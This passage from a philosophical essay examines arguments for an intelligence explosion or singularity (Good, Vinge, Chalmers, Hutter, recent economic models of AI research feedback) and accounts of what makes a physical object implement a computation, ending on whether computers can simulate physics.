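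Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines, whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological materials. This is substrate independence, the thesis that a mind or a computation can run on different physical materials without relevant change. The participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually suppose. If so, those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and Vinge thought a shortfall that large might mean no singularity ever happens. This dispute, which mattered a great deal to his forecast, has to be settled by studying neurons.

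### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a more careful argument. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

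1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If "defeater" covered everything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. With the narrower definition, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

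Chalmers supported premise 1 with what he called the emulation argument:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. Emulating it would produce AI.
4. So people will create AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.

He used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. A grandfather clock is a machine in this sense. The premise includes no claim about information, and its main opponents think that something outside the laws of nature affects the brain.

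Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers gave two reasons to think we will be able to do this. The first was that we can simulate any microphysical process as closely as we like, and therefore any machine made of such processes, which is close to the fully general simulation claim. The second was that biologists understand more and more about the body's machinery and show no sign of reaching a limit.

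The argument doesn't need the general claim that the universe is a computing system. If no computer could simulate some process near a black hole, premise 2 would be unaffected unless something similar happened in our brains. The emulation doesn't have to be exact either. Coffee changes the chemistry of a brain without making the drinker stupid, so a simulation with errors of that size would still be good enough.

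Chalmers therefore needs a *local claim*, that a machine could reproduce the brain processes on which intelligent behaviour depends. This does not imply that stones or stars compute. A surgeon can replace a failing heart with an artificial pump, which is good evidence that hearts pump but no evidence that everything does. The local claim doesn't imply that brains compute either. A program can simulate a brain whether or not the brain computes, just as it can simulate a falling stone whether or not the stone computes its landing time. Deciding whether a brain computes would require a theory of implementation, which explains what makes it true that an object performs a particular computation.

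The infopomorphic assumption also doesn't imply that a singularity will happen. If every physical system computes, then both brains and stones compute, so engineers can't learn from the assumption what makes brains more intelligent. The universe might compute in a way that no machine we build could imitate. Even if a machine could imitate a brain in principle, it might need more memory than anyone could ever build. And if the assumption is true today, it was also true in 1400, when nobody was close to creating an intelligence explosion.

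Chalmers's second argument for AI doesn't involve simulating anything. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster. A critic could reply that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Its success on Earth is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have nobody to notice. But whether evolution was lucky is a question about biology, and assuming that the universe computes doesn't answer it.

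### From human level to far beyond

Neither argument shows that AI would surpass human intelligence. For premise 2, Chalmers relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. He noted that sexual reproduction produces human intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not necessarily produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a perfect copy of an average brain has average intelligence. Chalmers thought that people would probably create AI by an extendible method such as machine learning, in which a program improves through exposure to data, or that emulated brains running on fast hardware would help to find one.

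Premise 3 depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If true, this fills the gap in Good's argument. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent however many generations follow, which is a mild improvement and not an explosion.

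Percentages like these require a way to measure intelligence, and many researchers doubt that there is a single thing to measure. Chalmers responded by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming may be an example, because good programmers can write programs that write better programs. If other abilities we care about, such as skill in science, increase along with such an ability, they will explode too.

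Chalmers only has to compare each machine with its successor in one respect, which we can do with a test of programming skill, whereas Smart needed a common quantity for atoms, genes, brains and machines to draw a single curve through them. This is a large advantage, but it means Chalmers loses the support of a long historical trend and has to argue for the proportionality thesis separately. He points to the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. This is suggestive, but a comparison between two humans is weak evidence about machines far beyond both.

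### Critics of thinking machines

Some critics reject the emulation argument itself. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computer can reproduce human thinking. According to Chalmers, Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, meaning a fixed procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. If so, the simulation claim is false. But Penrose still considers the brain a physical mechanism, so Chalmers replies that we could build machines that use the same quantum processes. He adds that nothing in the idea of a singularity requires AI to be computational.

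The reply is a fair defense of the local claim, which is about machines in general and not only computers, but it makes the timing much less certain. If thinking depends on physics that nobody yet understands, engineers may have to wait for physicists, and "before long" could be optimistic even if it means centuries.

The philosopher John Searle raises a different objection, that even a successful emulation of the brain might have no mind. A program might answer questions in perfect Chinese without understanding a word of them. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence purely by the outputs a system produces and would produce in other circumstances. An intelligence explosion needs better designs, and the speed of a chip doesn't depend on whether its designer understood anything.

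The definition does not show that Searle is wror, and whether an emulation is conscious would still matter a great deal to anyone who planned to move their mind into a computer. The definition also doesn't answer Penrose, who denies that a computer could produce the performance at all, or some dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical and affects what the brain does in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers considered the dualist objection perhaps the most important one remaining. He thought most of the evidence was against it, but he did not regard the matter as settled.

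Vinge wrote that we might never see a singularity if either Searle or Penrose was right. This seems too pessimistic, because one of the routes he listed was improving human brains, and improved brains would have whatever minds or quantum processes ordinary ones have.

Logan and Braga object that supporters of the singularity ignore most of what human intelligence includes, such as curiosity, imagination, emotions, wisdom and humour. Defining intelligence by performance partly answers this objection. If a scientist's curiosity affects what she discovers, a test of discoveries already takes it into account, and a machine with nothing that serves the same function will score badly. If curiosity doesn't affect the results, a machine doesn't need it. Logan and Braga could still be right that no machine will score well.

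Their evidence is a story about the detection of gravitational waves. A detector in Washington State registered a signal that looked like two neutron stars merging, but the automated program at a second detector, in Louisiana, had rejected the same signal because of a glitch. A scientist, Reed Essick, found the signal by checking the data by hand. The editors concluded that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence. One mistake by one program is poor evidence for "never", since programmers could write the next version to do what Essick did.

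### Thinking faster and thinking better

Another argument for a singularity concerns speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that machines as good as these engineers then take over the work. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them only one. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time in years is

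2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, after which the speed would be infinite.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, calls this a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level, and either could happen without the other. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used this example as an objection to the singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it with two of his other objections, that nobody quite knows how to measure intelligence and that there may be nothing special about the human level that would set off rapid self-improvement. None of the three objections concerns the nature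 of the universe.

Hutter found it surprisingly hard to say who would notice a speed explosion. A society of simulated people inside a computer would notice no change if everything in their world, including their clocks, sped up by the same factor. People outside would see its activity become too fast to follow and eventually, perhaps, indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. I. J. Good would presumably have answered by looking at the machines the society designed.

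The speed argument also assumes that everything involved in making a computer speeds up together. Hutter notes that people or robots still have to manufacture the hardware. Suppose that building each new generation takes six months, however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and so on, but never less than six months. Computers would eventually double in speed about twice a year, but their speed would never become infinite.

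Hutter assumes that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, which is the simulation claim with no exceptions. But he says that the assumption merely simplifies his discussion, "is seldom essential", and could be weakened or dropped. This seems right, since his simulated society needs a computer that can run minds, whether or not that computer could also simulate a distant galaxy.

Hutter's account also covers the two directions that Smart and Kurzweil predicted, without needing to give the universe a purpose. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer until it reaches the best that physics allows. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. Hutter thought both were already under way, since people were making computers faster and building more of them. He expected the balance between the two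 to depend on external constraints.

### Feedback in AI research

The current debate is about whether AI improves AI research enough to produce an explosion. *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of its own work, describes how chatbots at first wrote snippets of code for its staff and later systems wrote entire files. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how strong this feedback would have to be to produce an explosion.

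 They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used for training. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues find that this happens when

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

"Efficiency" here means how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. The middle factor, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The economists' rough estimate is 9 per cent, which makes the product of the three factors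 about 0.6. They conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining at present, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

In a note for METR (2026), the research organization where they work, two of the economists call the calibration behind these numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The speed of progress does not show whether progress is amplifying itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can start to do so before anyone sees it accelerate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that feedback alone implies no particular law of growth, since energy, experiments or human decisions may limit growth. Anthropic can report how much code its systems write, but code is only one input to research.

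Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong, for reasons related to laboratories. Proof that stones compute would not change any of the three factors. The question put to AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also did not mention a computing universe.

Respondents to the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* judged how likely it was that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technical progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical answer was between 41 and 60 per cent, as in earlier surveys since 2016.

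The table shows which of the five claims each argument needs. "Brains only" means the argument needs the claim to hold for human brains or their abilities, but for nothing else in nature.

| Argument | Description | Simulation | Process | Substance | Purpose | Other main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart: trend from atoms to machines | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | There is always a new material to move to |
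| Smart: developmental singularity | No | No | No | No | For the universe as a whole | Universes reproduce through black holes |
| Kurzweil: six epochs | For one date only | Brains only | No | No | No | Technology keeps speeding up |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | No | No | No | No | No | Better machines are better designers |
| Vinge: intelligent computers | No | Brains only | No | No | No | Hardware becomes powerful enough |
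| Vinge: improved human brains | No | No | No | No | No | Biologists can raise human intelligence |
| Chalmers: emulation | Brains only | Brains only | No | No | No | Emulation leads to an extendible method |
| Chalmers: evolution | No | No | No | No | No | Evolution did not need extraordinary luck |
| Solomonoff and Yudkowsky: speed explosion | No | Brains only | No | No | No | Manufacturing speeds up along with design |
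| Cunningham and colleagues: feedback in AI research | No | No | No | No | No | The product of the three factors exceeds 1 |

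## Conceptual analysis: what makes a physical object a computer

Of the singularity arguments in the table, only Smart's argument from the trend requires every physical system to compute. Whether every system does depends on what it takes to implement a computation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of implementation, which differ on whether a stone computes.

On the *simple mapping account*, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that the physical states occur in the order the computation prescribes. This suits ordinary computers well, since engineers match the voltages in a laptop to 0s and 1s.

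The account leaves some freedom in the matching. Take an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which is at either 4 or 7 volts. Its output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs → output, in volts | If 7 volts means 1 | If 4 volts means 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 → 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4, 7 → 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 7, 4 → 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7, 7 → 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

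A logic gate can be built to output 7 volts when both inputs are 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means 1 and 4 volts means 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the wiring favours either reading. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, cites an example of Ned Block's that uses the second assignment, along with Block's remark that such choices are only conventions.

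This freedom lets us choose between only a few computations. The gate gives a low output for three pairs of inputs and a high output for the fourth. Even if we used a different convention for each wire, the gate would not compute the function that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that function gives each result for two pairs.

### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He argued that any object, such as a rock, implements it between 12:00 and 12:07:

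1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. Divide the seven minutes into intervals of one minute. Let s₁ be the range of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the second, and so on up to s₇.
3. Let *a* be the condition of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* the condition of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
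4. Match *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, if we divide the time into enough intervals. Putnam used this result to argue against the theory that having a mind is a matter of performing the right computation, because on that theory the rock would have a mind too.

This argument makes every object a computer, which a believer in the process claim might welcome. But if a rock runs every program, we learn nothing about it from hearing that it computes.

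Searle reached a similar conclusion about the wall behind him. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as Wordstar, a word processor of the time. On the textbook definition of computation, he said, the wall is therefore running Wordstar. He admitted that a tighter definition would probably block this result. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are not physical features of anything. According to Searle, a thing is a computer only if somebody treats its states as symbols, so a computer could in principle be made of trained pigeons. Nobody thinks of making a carburettor out of pigeons, because engineers define carburettors by their physical effects. Searle repeated both arguments in a 1992 book, where, as Preston notes, he considered the one about symbols more fundamental.

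Searle was writing about brains, but the objection is an even bigger problem for Smart, who held that information processing is *intrinsic* to all physical structures. On the simple mapping account, all physical structures do compute, but the computation isn't intrinsic to them, since a rock computes only what somebody matches it to.

Still, Searle's objection goes too far. We choose whether 7 volts means 1 or 0, but the gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, however we label the voltages. One could reasonably identify the computation with this pattern and treat "AND" and "OR" as two names for it.

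### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied to Putnam that an object must do more than match an automaton's states during a single run to implement it. The object must also be one that would have moved to the right next state if it had been in a different state.

Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent it into a physical state outside all seven ranges, and the matching would then have failed. And if the automaton's table also includes a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule, because the run never reached C. Putnam matched only the automaton's *trace*, the series of states it goes through on one occasion. A film of a pocket calculator working out 2 + 2 also has the right trace, but it can't be given a different sum to work out.

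Chalmers then showed how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is put in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and a scratch on the surface as the dial. For each position of the dial, the clock provides a new series of physical states, which we can match to a new series of the automaton's states until all the automaton's states are matched. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never occur. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

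Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too simple to matter, because each of their states has only one possible next state. Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. These seem to be very different computations. Yet if the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can map its states to those of the prime tester so that every transition matches.

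His solution was to require the states to have parts. For example, a rule might use which of three lamps are on now to determine which will be on next. An object implements this rule only if it has three parts, in three different places, that would affect one another as the rule prescribes from any of the eight starting combinations of on and off. Hardly any object implements a complicated rule with many parts. One can still get around this requirement by making every part record the previous state of all the parts, but with three parts the records triple in size at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, and the object soon becomes larger than the known universe.

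On this account, whether something implements a computation is an objective matter, and Searle's wall almost certainly isn't running Wordstar. The gate implements both AND and OR, since it has the right transitions under either convention. Such cases trouble Shagrir in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, because if the right computation were enough for a mind, one object might have several minds. Chalmers accepted that a future computer running two AI programs might have two minds, but neither his view nor Shagrir's implies that every rock is a computer.

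Chalmers thought the cheating giant should not count as an implementation, but he couldn't say exactly what it lacks. He also conceded that every physical system implements a trivial automaton with only one state. The process claim is therefore true after all, but only because "computing" includes staying in the same state forever.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements an automaton's trace over a finite period. This reply has some force in debates about consciousness, since it is hard to see how something my brain would have done, but didn't, could affect what I feel now. It has less force as a point about computation, because when we call something a calculator, we mostly mean what it would do if we pressed other keys.

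### Functions and information

In his *mechanistic account* of 2015, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini added the condition that a computer must have computing as its function. Its parts must work together to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A stone fails this condition because it has no function, and a heart fails because its function is to move blood in particular.

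This account can explain mistakes, which is one of Piccinini's tests for a theory of computation, according to a *Review of Physical Computation*. A calculator with a faulty chip that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has computed wrongly. If air resistance makes a stone land late, the stone has not made an error about its landing time.

Smart said that information processing is both a process and a purpose, and the mechanistic account also connects the two. If Piccinini is right, nothing can process information without having something like a purpose. A defender of Smart would therefore have to show that atoms have functions before showing that they compute, and in familiar cases functions come from designers or natural selection.

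Piccinini and Neal Anderson, an electrical engineer, returned to mappings in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They call their theory the *robust mapping account* in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. Its central condition is that an object's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they stand for.

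This test excludes Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial. Suppose that in some automaton, states C and D both lead to E. Once the automaton is in E, its state doesn't show whether it came from C or D. But the rock's dial position differs depending on whether the run began in C or D, so the rock's physical state carries more information about the computation than E does. A memory cell in a laptop passes the test if, once it has switched to 1, it keeps no trace of its earlier value.

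In his review *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, the philosopher Luke Kersten (2026) explains how Anderson and Piccinini grade descriptions of an object as a computer. A description is *weak* if the object's lawful changes merely match those of the computation, *robust* if the information matches as well, and *strong* if somebody could also use the object for computing. Laptops meet the strong standard. The rock with a clock and a dial meets only the weak one, which is not enough to make it a computer.

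Anderson and Piccinini conclude that not every physical system performs a great many computations, and that some perform none. They think brains do compute, but that only research on neurons can establish how. None of this undermines the emulation argument for AI. Even Searle, who denied that brains are intrinsically computers, thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain.

The robust mapping account applies only indirectly to the view that physical reality is itself computation, because a mapping needs something physical to map from. Anderson and Piccinini reject that view partly because they think consciousness involves qualities that go beyond computation. Kersten finds part of their case about consciousness too hasty, and readers who agree with Kersten have less reason to reject the view. Anderson and Piccinini's analysis therefore gives weaker grounds for rejecting the substance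 claim than for rejecting the process claim, but this is not evidence that the substance claim is true.

### The case for a computing nature

Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller (2009), in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems*, disagree about whether everything could be computing. Müller, a philosopher who takes the sceptical side, begins by listing what the view might mean. The strongest version is that the universe is a computer. A weaker version is that all processes are computations. Weaker still is the claim that describing all processes as computations is useful in science, and the weakest is that we can describe them *as if* they were computations. He also lists the thesis that a process is computational only because somebody describes it that way.

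Dodig-Crnkovic accepted nearly the whole list, asking only to replace the "as if" with talk of models. She should have been more selective, because if a process is computational only when someone describes it that way, then computation is not intrinsic to anything, and the universe was not a computer before anyone existed to describe it.

Her best arguments don't depend on this concession. Turing's machine receives an input, follows a procedure and stops with an answer. Operating systems and the internet are meant to keep running, and we judge them by how well they respond to changing conditions, much as we might judge an organism. Computer scientists therefore already have reasons to want a broader concept of computation. In *Alan Turing's Legacy*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2012) applies her own broad definition to Turing's 1952 model, in which reacting chemicals produce the spots and stripes on animal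 skins. Turing did not claim that the chemicals were computing, but they are if every change in an informational structure counts as computation. She hopes that a common framework for physics, life and mind will bring biology some of the success that mathematics has had in physics.

Dodig-Crnkovic also answers several standard objections. One is that a computing universe would need a source for its input and somewhere to send its output. Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli (2012), in *Computing Nature*, reply that each state is the input for the next, so the universe needs nothing outside itself. The view also doesn't require the world to move in discrete steps, since analogue computers work with continuous quantities. Another objection is that computation is too powerful a metaphor to cover everything. Dodig-Crnkovic (2017), in *Nature as a network of morphological infocomputational processes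 for cognitive agents*, answers that different kinds of computation occur at different levels, such as molecules, cells and societies.

These are good reasons to broaden Turing's definition, but a definition can be broad enough to include the internet and the brain without including stones. Knowing that there are many kinds of computation also doesn't answer Müller's main question, which was what a non-computational process would look like.

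Dodig-Crnkovic replied by comparing her view with atomism. Democritus held that there are only atoms and empty space. Strictly speaking, he was wrong, since atoms have parts and empty space is not empty, yet few ideas have been more productive. She therefore thinks we should treat pancomputationalism as a research programme and judge it by how much we learn from it.

This is the strongest point in its favour, because it shows that a claim about everything need not be empty. But atomists could say what would have proved them wrong. If matter had been continuous, as Aristotle believed, there would have been no reason to expect chemical elements to combine in ratios of small whole numbers. Dodig-Crnkovic says her view would be false if somebody discovered a process that was impossible to understand as computational. If every change of structure is computation by definition, though, nobody could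 discover such a process.

She does say that a model or mechanism must make a process's behaviour predictable for the process to be a computation, which might exclude something. Physicists can predict that half the atoms in a piece of radium will decay within about 1,600 years, but standard quantum mechanics provides no way to predict when a particular atom will decay. If computation requires individual events to be predictable, radioactive decay is a counterexample to pancomputationalism. If predicting the statistics is enough, the condition excludes very little.

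Müller accuses Dodig-Crnkovic of claiming a stronger thesis than she defends. He notes, for instance, that different machines can perform the same computation and all produce the result 0, while a switch ends up in a particular position on only some of them. He argues that the machine therefore moves the switch, not the computation as such. Dodig-Crnkovic answers that computers control robots and launch rockets. Müller agrees that computers have such effects, but says the question was whether computations have them apart from the hardware. His accusation seems fair here.

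### Theory or metaphor

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, argues that the view works only as a metaphor. He wrote the paper as a commentary on one by Dodig-Crnkovic and finished the manuscript in November 2008, before the dialogue. A copy went online in 2025.

He asks us to imagine a ball that bounces until it comes to rest, and a pancomputationalist who says that this is all computation. The remark might mean that bouncing is nothing but computing, that computation completely explains the ball's movements, or only that we can usefully describe the ball as computing.

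Müller thinks the first reading leads to absurdity. If physical processes were nothing but computations, two processes that performed the same computation would be the same physical process. But two quite different machines can run the same program. A computer model that performed a hurricane's computation would also have to be a hurricane. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Müller quotes, similarly argues that if the laws of computation are independent of the hardware, they can't explain the hardware.

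A defender could reasonably reply that if the universe is a computation at the lowest level, the laptop running the model is part of that computation too, and at that level it does something very different from a hurricane. The two share a program only at a higher level, as two books can tell the same story in different words. Müller's argument also does not apply to Smart, who does not claim that things consist of computation. A thing can compute without consisting of computation, as a laptop does.

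Against the second reading, Müller argues that a physical process never settles which computation it performs. His example is the string 000110111001. Suppose we learn that the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

Müller says we might take this table for addition, but its output is 1 when the inputs are the same, and 0 + 0 is not 1. If we swap all the 0s and 1s, the table does show addition. It leaves out only the digit carried in 1 + 1, so the example supports his point even better than he suggests.

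This may not defeat the theory. Physicists can explain why water boils whether they give its temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a computational theory of the ball might likewise come in several equivalent versions. Müller gives pancomputationalists good reason to say more precisely what they mean, but he doesn't show that they could never have a theory.

### A dilemma for the process claim

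Müller also complained that he could no longer make out the borders of Dodig-Crnkovic's concept of computing. For someone who wants to use the process claim in an argument for a singularity, the complaint leads to a dilemma:

1. An account of implementation either counts every physical system as a computer or excludes some.
2. If it counts every system, the process claim is true, but nothing about acceleration follows from it.
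3. If it excludes some, calling a thing a computer has consequences, but most physical systems turn out not to be computers.
4. So on no account is the process claim both true and useful in an argument for acceleration.

The table shows which objects each account includes. The last row is Smart's own definition from 2001.

| What a thing needs in order to compute | Laptop | Brain | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
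| States that match one run of a computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it runs every program without input |
| Separate parts with all the right transitions | Yes | Yes | Trivial computations only |
| The function of manipulating states by a rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| States with exactly the computation's information | Yes | Yes, if neurons bear it out | No |
| Any change in an informational structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
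| An encoded representation of its surroundings | With suitable programs | Yes | No |

Premise 2 is clearly right about the simple mapping account. If rocks run every program, they did so before life on Earth, and nothing later in the history of the universe could add a new one. The one-state automaton that Chalmers finds in every physical system doesn't help either, because it never does anything new.

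Dodig-Crnkovic's definition is more promising because change comes in degrees. But if every change counts, the definition has the same problem as Lloyd's, under which a pebble scores about as high as an inchworm. She would presumably say that complexity matters more than the amount of change, and she does describe a universe whose informational structures become increasingly complex. If that is true, it might support a forecast of acceleration. But the forecast would then rest entirely on the growth of complexity, which we could describe just as well without calling it computation.

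As for premise 3, calling an object a computer does have consequences under strict accounts. If two objects implement the same structured automaton, each part of one responds to the other parts as its counterpart in the second object does. Engineers would therefore learn something about what to build from discovering that a brain implements a certain automaton. But gravel and gas clouds don't count as computers under these accounts, and it would be enough to undermine Smart's argument if atoms didn't, because his trend starts with them.

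Smart's definition is strict if we take representation seriously, because a thing that represents its surroundings can get them wrong. A fish can mistake a metal lure for food, but an atom can't be mistaken about the light it absorbs. Smart's defender could adopt a looser idea that Dodig-Crnkovic takes from the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, in which one system has information about another if their configurations are correlated. Atoms would then qualify, but so would a dented bucket, since its shape is correlated with that of the object that dented it.

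The defender's best reply is to reject premise 1 by arguing that computing comes in degrees. Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli report Hector Zenil's proposal to characterize computing by how programmable a system is, which depends on how it can react to outside stimuli. A stone would presumably score close to zero and a brain much higher. Everything also has a temperature, yet learning that something is getting hotter is still informative. A scale of programmability could even provide the common unit that Smart's trend needs.

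This escapes the dilemma, but the process claim now adds little to the argument. It means only that everything computes at least a little, and for most of the universe the amount might be negligible. That doesn't show that computation is increasing anywhere, so Smart would need measurements showing that the highest scores have risen faster and faster. Programmability may not be the right thing for him to measure, because a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. On a scale that ignored speed and memory, machines would have reached the maximum score in the 1940s, with no increase possible since then.

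## Mathematical results: whether a computer could reproduce the physical world

A computer might be able to imitate stones whether or not stones themselves compute. The simulation claim is that a computer could imitate any physical system to any accuracy we want. Several theorems seem to contradict this.

### From clerks to physics

The usual starting point is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. According to this thesis, Turing's machines can work out anything a clerk could by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove it, because "following fixed rules" is not a mathematical term. But Church and others defined calculation in ways very different from Turing's, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

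There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

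The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, but people often apply it to nature as well. Whitworth (2010), in *The emergence of the physical world from information processing*, takes it to mean that some finite program can simulate any output we can specify, and infers that a program could simulate a lawful universe. But we can specify the set of all programs that halt, and no program can determine, for every program, whether it belongs to that set. The laws of nature could likewise be exact and still have consequences that no machine can calculate.

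Extending claims about what clerks can calculate to physical processes such as storms requires a principle about physics. In 1985, Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each published the principle that a universal computer, one that can run any program, can simulate every physical process. It is now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

Wolfram wrote that the principle would hold if physical systems have a finite density of information and can transmit information only at a finite rate, in a space with finitely many dimensions. Under these conditions, a program predicting what will happen in a room during the next second needs data only about things near enough to affect the room within that second, and that region contains finitely many bits. If time also advances in steps, the law that turns these bits into the next step's bits can be written as a finite table, which a computer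 with enough memory could store. Whether nature meets Wolfram's conditions is an empirical question.

Deutsch pointed out that classical physics does not obey the principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Classical physics describes positions and speeds with real numbers, which can have infinite sequences of digits that no computer can calculate. He proposed that quantum physics might obey the principle, with a quantum computer as the universal machine. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of everything a quantum computer might do, though it may take enormously longer. So if reproducing a random process only requires getting its probabilities right, the two machines can simulate the same systems and differ only in speed.

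### Fifty steps of a simple rule

The logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), illustrates the trouble with real numbers. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.9943 and about 0.0225. The numbers keep jumping about, and a small error in the first one soon makes the later ones badly wrong.

We can work out how soon. Write x as sin²(πθ). Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ)

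so each step simply doubles θ. We can drop any whole number in front of the point, since it makes no difference to the result. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. For x = 0.3, θ begins 0.00101111, and the next values begin 0.0101111, 0.101111 and 0.01111. Each step uses up one binary digit, or one bit of precision.

An ordinary computer number has 53 bits of precision, so it starts with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. After fifty doublings the error is about 0.1, and a few steps later it is as large as the whole range and the computer's answers are unrelated to the true ones.

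This does not refute the simulation claim. To get 53 correct bits after a thousand steps, we need to start with about 1,053, which a computer can easily handle. In *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012), Zenil notes that a process can be unpredictable in practice and still computable. The digits of π, for example, look random, but a short program can produce as many of them as we like.

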